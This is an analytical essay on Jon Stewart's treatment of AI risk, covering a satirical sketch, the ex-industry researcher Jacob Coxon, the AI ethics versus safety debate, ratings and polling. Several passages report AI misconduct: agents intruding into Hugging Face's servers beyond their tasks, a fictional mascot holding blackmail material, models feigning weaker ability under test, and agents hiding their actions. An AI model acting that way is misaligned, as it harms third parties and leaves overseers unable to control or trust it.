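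This is cruder than anything in the Hinton interview but close to its argument about the off switch, in which AI gets its way by being persuasive. Jolly tries charm first and has some blackmail material in reserve. The sketch doesn't make clear whether Jolly is speaking for Meta or for itself, so the threat could be either a company misusing its AI or a company losing control of it. According to The A.V. Club, Stewart ended by saying that people had handed over their agency as a species to make writing emails a little easier. That complaint applies in both cases, and perhaps he didn't think the difference would matter much to people whose water had stopped running.

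The structure is close to that of the 2024 monologue. Both begin with a montage of grand promises, bring in executives' franker remarks, move on to politicians who won't act, and make fun of a silly consumer product. The 2024 joke, about a toast helper, was that AI could do so little, whereas the 2026 joke about Jolly requires AI that can do almost anything. The lawmakers in 2024 didn't understand AI, but Trump and Cruz appear as people who have heard the warnings and want to go ahead. Stewart followed the 2024 monologue with a regulator, Lina Khan, who told him that existing laws already applied, and the 2026 one with someone who had just left the industry in alarm.

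### Jacob Coxon

Coxon is British and was 27 at the time. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (Previty, 2026), an article in the tabloid RadarOnline, is the source for these details. If they are accurate, he gave up money to leave, and his warning could reduce the value of his OpenAI shares. That is good evidence that he means what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

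After resigning, Coxon accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A self-improving system would do the work of researchers like him, with each version helping to build a more capable one. If this worked well enough, AI might improve faster than anyone could test it. The accord's auditors would then still be finishing their report on one model when its successor was already in use. IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) summarises Coxon's warning on the show as being about rapid and unregulated development, which Stewart had also just complained about.

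Stewart asked Coxon when he had first seen the danger in his work. Coxon described an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He stressed that the agents had "worked together of their own accord", as Austin reported in *'More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026).

OpenAI's own account supports him on the main point but gives a less dramatic motive. The company first treated the intrusion as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had been "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The models therefore chose the method "of their own accord", but people gave them the tasks. This makes the incident more relevant to Stewart's earlier difficulty with the idea of a takeover. He had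 told Hinton that he imagined an AI with an ego, convinced that it knew better. The agents at Hugging Face didn't need an ego or that conviction to use a forbidden method on a difficult task.

The incident was still a long way from a takeover. The agents acted against their makers' wishes, which is the first half of loss of control, but OpenAI was later able to investigate them and publish its findings. That could reassure someone who expects the companies to learn from such failures. The speed of development worries Coxon, because more capable agents might be better at hiding what they do, and the companies would have less time to learn from each failure.

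Austin reports that Stewart and Coxon also debated the pros and cons of the "utopia" that technology leaders promise. By the end, Stewart said he was "dumbstruck" and added, "This is more sobering than I imagined it to be." He was shocked by how few people in the industry had spoken up, asking, "Ten of you? Fifteen?"

His guess was too low if it included everyone who had stated the danger. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, among them Hinton, Amodei and Sam Altman, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His guess was closer if it counted only people who had resigned over the danger. The difference between the number who warned and the number who resigned could count for or against Coxon. Hubinger, for example, gave the 10 percent estimate and stayed. Perhaps most insiders don't really believe the figures they give, or they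 believe them but stay because they think they can do more good that way or because the pay is very good.

Coxon had also claimed that people in the field privately accept a real chance of human extinction within ten years, and some of them confirmed this in public, Hubinger within a day. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano's "very near term" is hard to square with Hubinger's view that the current risk is low, unless things change quickly.

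Anthropic's leadership could not easily contradict Coxon, because Amodei accepted that the risks were real and wanted development to slow down. He and Coxon disagreed over whether a company that believes this should keep building AI. The usual defence is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for cautious people to be among those building it. The administration's position was further from Coxon's. Sacks presented the accord as the companies taking responsibility. The accord answers the charge of recklessness only if the companies keep to it, and it doesn't address self-improvement.

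## Stewart between AI ethics and AI safety, and his reach with the public

Coxon's warning is part of a dispute that began before Stewart's first AI segment. The *AI safety camp* consists of researchers and advocates whose main concern is that advanced AI could escape control or cause a catastrophe. The *AI ethics camp* gives priority to present harms, such as bias, surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated corporate power. The two camps clashed publicly over an open letter in spring 2023.

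### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk and more than 2,000 others signed it. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper whose title likens language models to parrots because they string words together by probability without understanding them.

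Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. They responded formally on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the discussion towards "imagined 'powerful digital minds'", quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary accompanying *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes the harms of "so-called AI" as "real and present" and attributes them to what people and corporations do with it.

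One objection to talk of extinction is that it promotes the product by making it sound extraordinary. The other is that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published the safety camp's best-known text, a statement on extinction signed by Hinton and hundreds of others (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its single sentence ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't specify how AI might kill everyone or what anybody should do about it. The lack of detail probably made it easier for the heads of three competing companies, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to sign.

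The charge of flattering their own products is plausible for those three, though their warning could still be true even if it was also good advertising. The charge is less plausible for Hinton, who had just left Google, or for the pandemic and climate scientists who signed and had no AI to sell. Meta's leaders also had a product to flatter, but they didn't sign.

The safety camp replies that people can worry about extinction and present harms at the same time. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the same release that governments should confront the threat to human existence "as we grapple with" misuse and misinformation. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out both sides. The title of a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, sums up the safety camp's answer.

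### Where Stewart agrees with each camp

Stewart doesn't side with either camp in his three main treatments of AI, so placing him is a matter of interpretation. In 2024 he was closer to the ethics camp, since he talked about jobs and fake phone calls and laughed at the industry's promises. But he lists fewer present harms than ethics researchers do, and the recaps of both monologues don't mention racist and sexist bias, one of their central concerns. DAIR wants regulators to prevent "exploitative labor practices", which would cover the badly paid workers who label data for AI companies, while Stewart mostly worries about people losing their jobs.

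Stewart agrees with the ethics camp most fully about corporate power. DAIR's claim that harms result from what people and corporations do is close to his view up to the Hinton interview, in which he still thought of AI as a tool with an owner. The claim also fits his fear of "weaponized bad actors". But people in the safety camp share both concerns. Hendrycks lists malicious use among the immediate risks, and Coxon is at least as angry with the companies as he is.

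Loss of control divides the camps, and Stewart has moved towards the safety side on it. He told Hinton that a language model was "merely a statistical exercise", which is roughly the "stochastic parrot" view, and Hinton spent some time arguing him out of it. A year later Stewart gave Coxon a sympathetic hearing on national television. He is unlikely to have done that if he regarded such warnings as fearmongering, though he may not share Coxon's estimate of the danger.

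His remedy combines the two. His call to "slow this down" is close to the pause letter's proposal, but he does not specify six months or a threshold at GPT-4. Hinton had been less hopeful. In a passage Ott quotes, he told Stewart that "we're not going to stop the development" because AI could do so much good, and that people should try to make it safe. Stewart's other demand, that companies should not regulate themselves, fits both the ethics camp's call for transparency and accountability and the safety camp's call for independent testing for dangerous behaviour.

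That second demand rests on the argument he uses most, that a firm with a financial interest should not judge its own dangers. The argument applies to layoffs, monopoly and extinction, so he can use it without choosing between the ethics and safety camps. But it applies to warnings as well as reassurances. Mitchell used it against the pause letter, telling Reuters that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI". The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer. Both Stewart and Mitchell could use the fact that Musk signed the letter asking for a pause and then, in 2026, the White House accord, which doesn't include one.

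Stewart generally cites financial interest as a reason to distrust only the executives who say that everything will be fine. If he also applied this argument to the frightened ones, he would have a good case for outside inspectors but no estimate of the risk, because an executive's financial interest is a reason to consult someone else and doesn't show that the executive is wrong.

### Does extinction talk distract people?

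If the ethics camp is right that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, Stewart's October 2026 episode may have set back the cause he took up in April 2024. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

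The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. The LessWrong post notes that she had called the long-term worry "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias she had probably didn't favour the safety camp.

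This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about Stewart. His viewers chose to watch him, and they get ten minutes of jokes from someone many of them have trusted for years, which could have a larger effect than a few headlines, or a different one. The experiments also measured individual worry, whereas the ethics camp is at least as concerned about what legislators, journalists and funders spend their time on. Airtime is limited, so ten minutes on superintelligence leave less time for biased software, even if nobody in the audience becomes less worried about it.

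Stewart reduced this problem in October 2026 by discussing the threat to jobs as well as the threat to the human species in his monologue. The A.V. Club's critic also moved from the mascot's request for power of attorney to a bitter aside about the surveillance of immigrants, so the programme's focus on extinction did not distract at least one viewer from present concerns.

Another experiment suggests that Stewart's jobs material, including the "people tax", may have been more effective than the missiles at engaging the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity to their own lives. Messages about employment, relationships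 or mental health raise concern more readily. Several of the researchers work for organisations that run public campaigns, so they have a professional interest in choosing the right message, but their result agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi's participants said worried them most.

### Who watches

The April 2024 clip had a million views in less than half a day, according to iMore. Stewart's return to the show that February drew 930,000 viewers on Comedy Central and 1.85 million with simulcasts and a repeat (Palmeri, 2024, *Jon Stewart’s return brings ‘Daily Show’ audience to highest level*). The clip's audience was therefore roughly the size of a television audience, although an online view can be much shorter than watching an episode. Television ratings don't cover the Hinton interview, which was a podcast.

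The best guide to the television audience for the October 2026 episode is the second quarter of that year, when *The Daily Show* averaged 1.18 million viewers, counting people who watched within a week, according to LateNighter's *Here Are Final Late Night Ratings for Q2 2026* (2026). About a fifth of them (246,000) were aged 18 to 49, so most of the rest must have been 50 or older. The audience was still young for late-night television, as the share aged 18 to 49 was about 12 percent for Jimmy Kimmel and 7 percent for Greg Gutfeld on Fox News.

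Those averages cover all four nights, but Stewart hosts only on Mondays. Among people aged 18 to 49, a typical episode with another host drew an audience 81 percent the size of his, up from 55 percent a year earlier, according to LateNighter's *The Daily Show’s Bench Got a Lot Stronger This Spring* (2026). By that ratio, a Stewart Monday reached a little under 300,000 people in that age group.

It is harder to establish whether his audience is growing. In an announcement dated 19 October 2026, reproduced in The Futon Critic's *Jon Stewart to Host Comedy Central's "The Daily Show" Through 2028* (2026), Comedy Central said the show had just had its best third quarter since 2018. But in February 2026 the ratings company Nielsen adopted a higher estimate of how many people watch traditional television, which raised cable channels' 2026 figures and left the older ones unchanged. LateNighter withdrew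 its own growth figures for the show when a reader pointed this out. According to the small print of Comedy Central's announcement, the recent numbers also combine Nielsen's panel with other data, while the historical ones use only the panel. The show may well be more popular than it was, but this comparison can't establish that.

The numbers are much larger online. The show's YouTube channel had more than 13.7 million subscribers in February 2026, according to TV Insider's *‘The Daily Show’ Has Huge Ratings Swing* (2026), and Comedy Central put its social media views at 1.9 billion. That figure counts plays, not people, and covers every host and subject. AI doesn't seem to draw the biggest audiences. In LateNighter's *Jon Stewart Reigns Over Most-Watched Late-Night Clips of 2025*, Kimmel's return after ABC had taken him off the air ranked second, with more than 23 million views, and Stewart's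 "Trump-approved" monologue on the same affair ranked third.

### What watching does to people

Reaching people doesn't necessarily change their minds, and the best-known experiment on *The Daily Show* found an effect that Stewart might not want. In "The Daily Show Effect" (2006), the political scientists Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris showed college students the programme's jokes about George W. Bush and John Kerry, the candidates in the 2004 presidential election. Afterwards, the students thought less of both men, were more cynical about elections and the news media, and were more confident that they understood politics.

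In a 2007 Pew Research Center survey, about half the regular viewers of *The Daily Show* and its spin-off *The Colbert Report* were in the best-informed group, compared with about a third of all adults. That could be because the shows inform people, or because jokes about the news are funnier to people who already follow it.

Both studies are old, and most of today's viewers are well past college. But if the effect on cynicism still holds, it is a problem for Stewart's position on AI. He wants the government to restrain the companies, yet he spent the last part of his 2024 monologue showing that lawmakers don't understand the technology. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the companies are dangerous and that nobody competent is available to stop them. The Hinton interview seems less likely to have this effect because so much of it is explanation, though it might also leave some listeners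 overconfident. Ott, for instance, told his readers that AI models under test "already pretend to be dumber than they are", although researchers have seen only some models do this.

Stewart did not claim much for his own effect when Michelle Obama asked him, on her podcast in August 2026, whether comedy helps or hurts the political climate. *Stewart Struggles To Say Daily Show Is Beneficial* (Christy, 2026) reports that he "struggled" to call shows like his beneficial but defended them as discourse in "good faith". Christy writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site devoted to criticising the media, so "struggled" may be unkind. The good-faith defence concerns the comedian's motives and leaves open how the jokes affect the audience.

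### Polls and votes

Americans were worried about AI before Stewart said much about it. In May 2023, eleven months before his toast routine, a Center for AI Safety press release mentioned a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. In Pew surveys, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 50 percent in June 2025. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT, and the share then stayed roughly flat while Stewart was mocking AI companies on television.

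Stewart's influence would be hard to detect in such polls even if he were very persuasive. An audience of 1.18 million is less than half of one percent of American adults, so converting all of them would barely move a national poll. Online viewers would add to that, but many of them presumably agreed with him already. Any rise in concern after October 2026 would also be hard to attribute to him, because Coxon's resignation, the accord and the news about OpenAI's models hacking other companies all came within a few weeks of the episode. To measure his effect, researchers would have to question the same people before and after the episode, or randomly assign some of them to watch it.

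Stewart's political influence was clearer in his campaign for veterans' health care. He spent years lobbying with veterans' groups for what became the PACT Act, which extended care and benefits to people made ill by toxic exposures, including smoke from the burn pits where the military disposed of waste. Senate Republicans blocked the bill in July 2022, although the Senate had passed a nearly identical version 84 to 14 in June. Stewart denounced them by name outside the Capitol, where veterans were camping on the steps. Six days after Republicans blocked the bill, the Senate passed it 86 to 11.

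Even there he can't take all the credit, since veterans' groups did much of the work and most senators had already voted for the bill once. But he could name the bill and the senators holding it up, and he stood next to people who were already ill. On AI he has criticized executives, lawmakers and a president, but he proposed slowing down without naming a bill, a threshold or a deadline. A viewer persuaded by the October episode would not have learned from it what to ask a senator to do.
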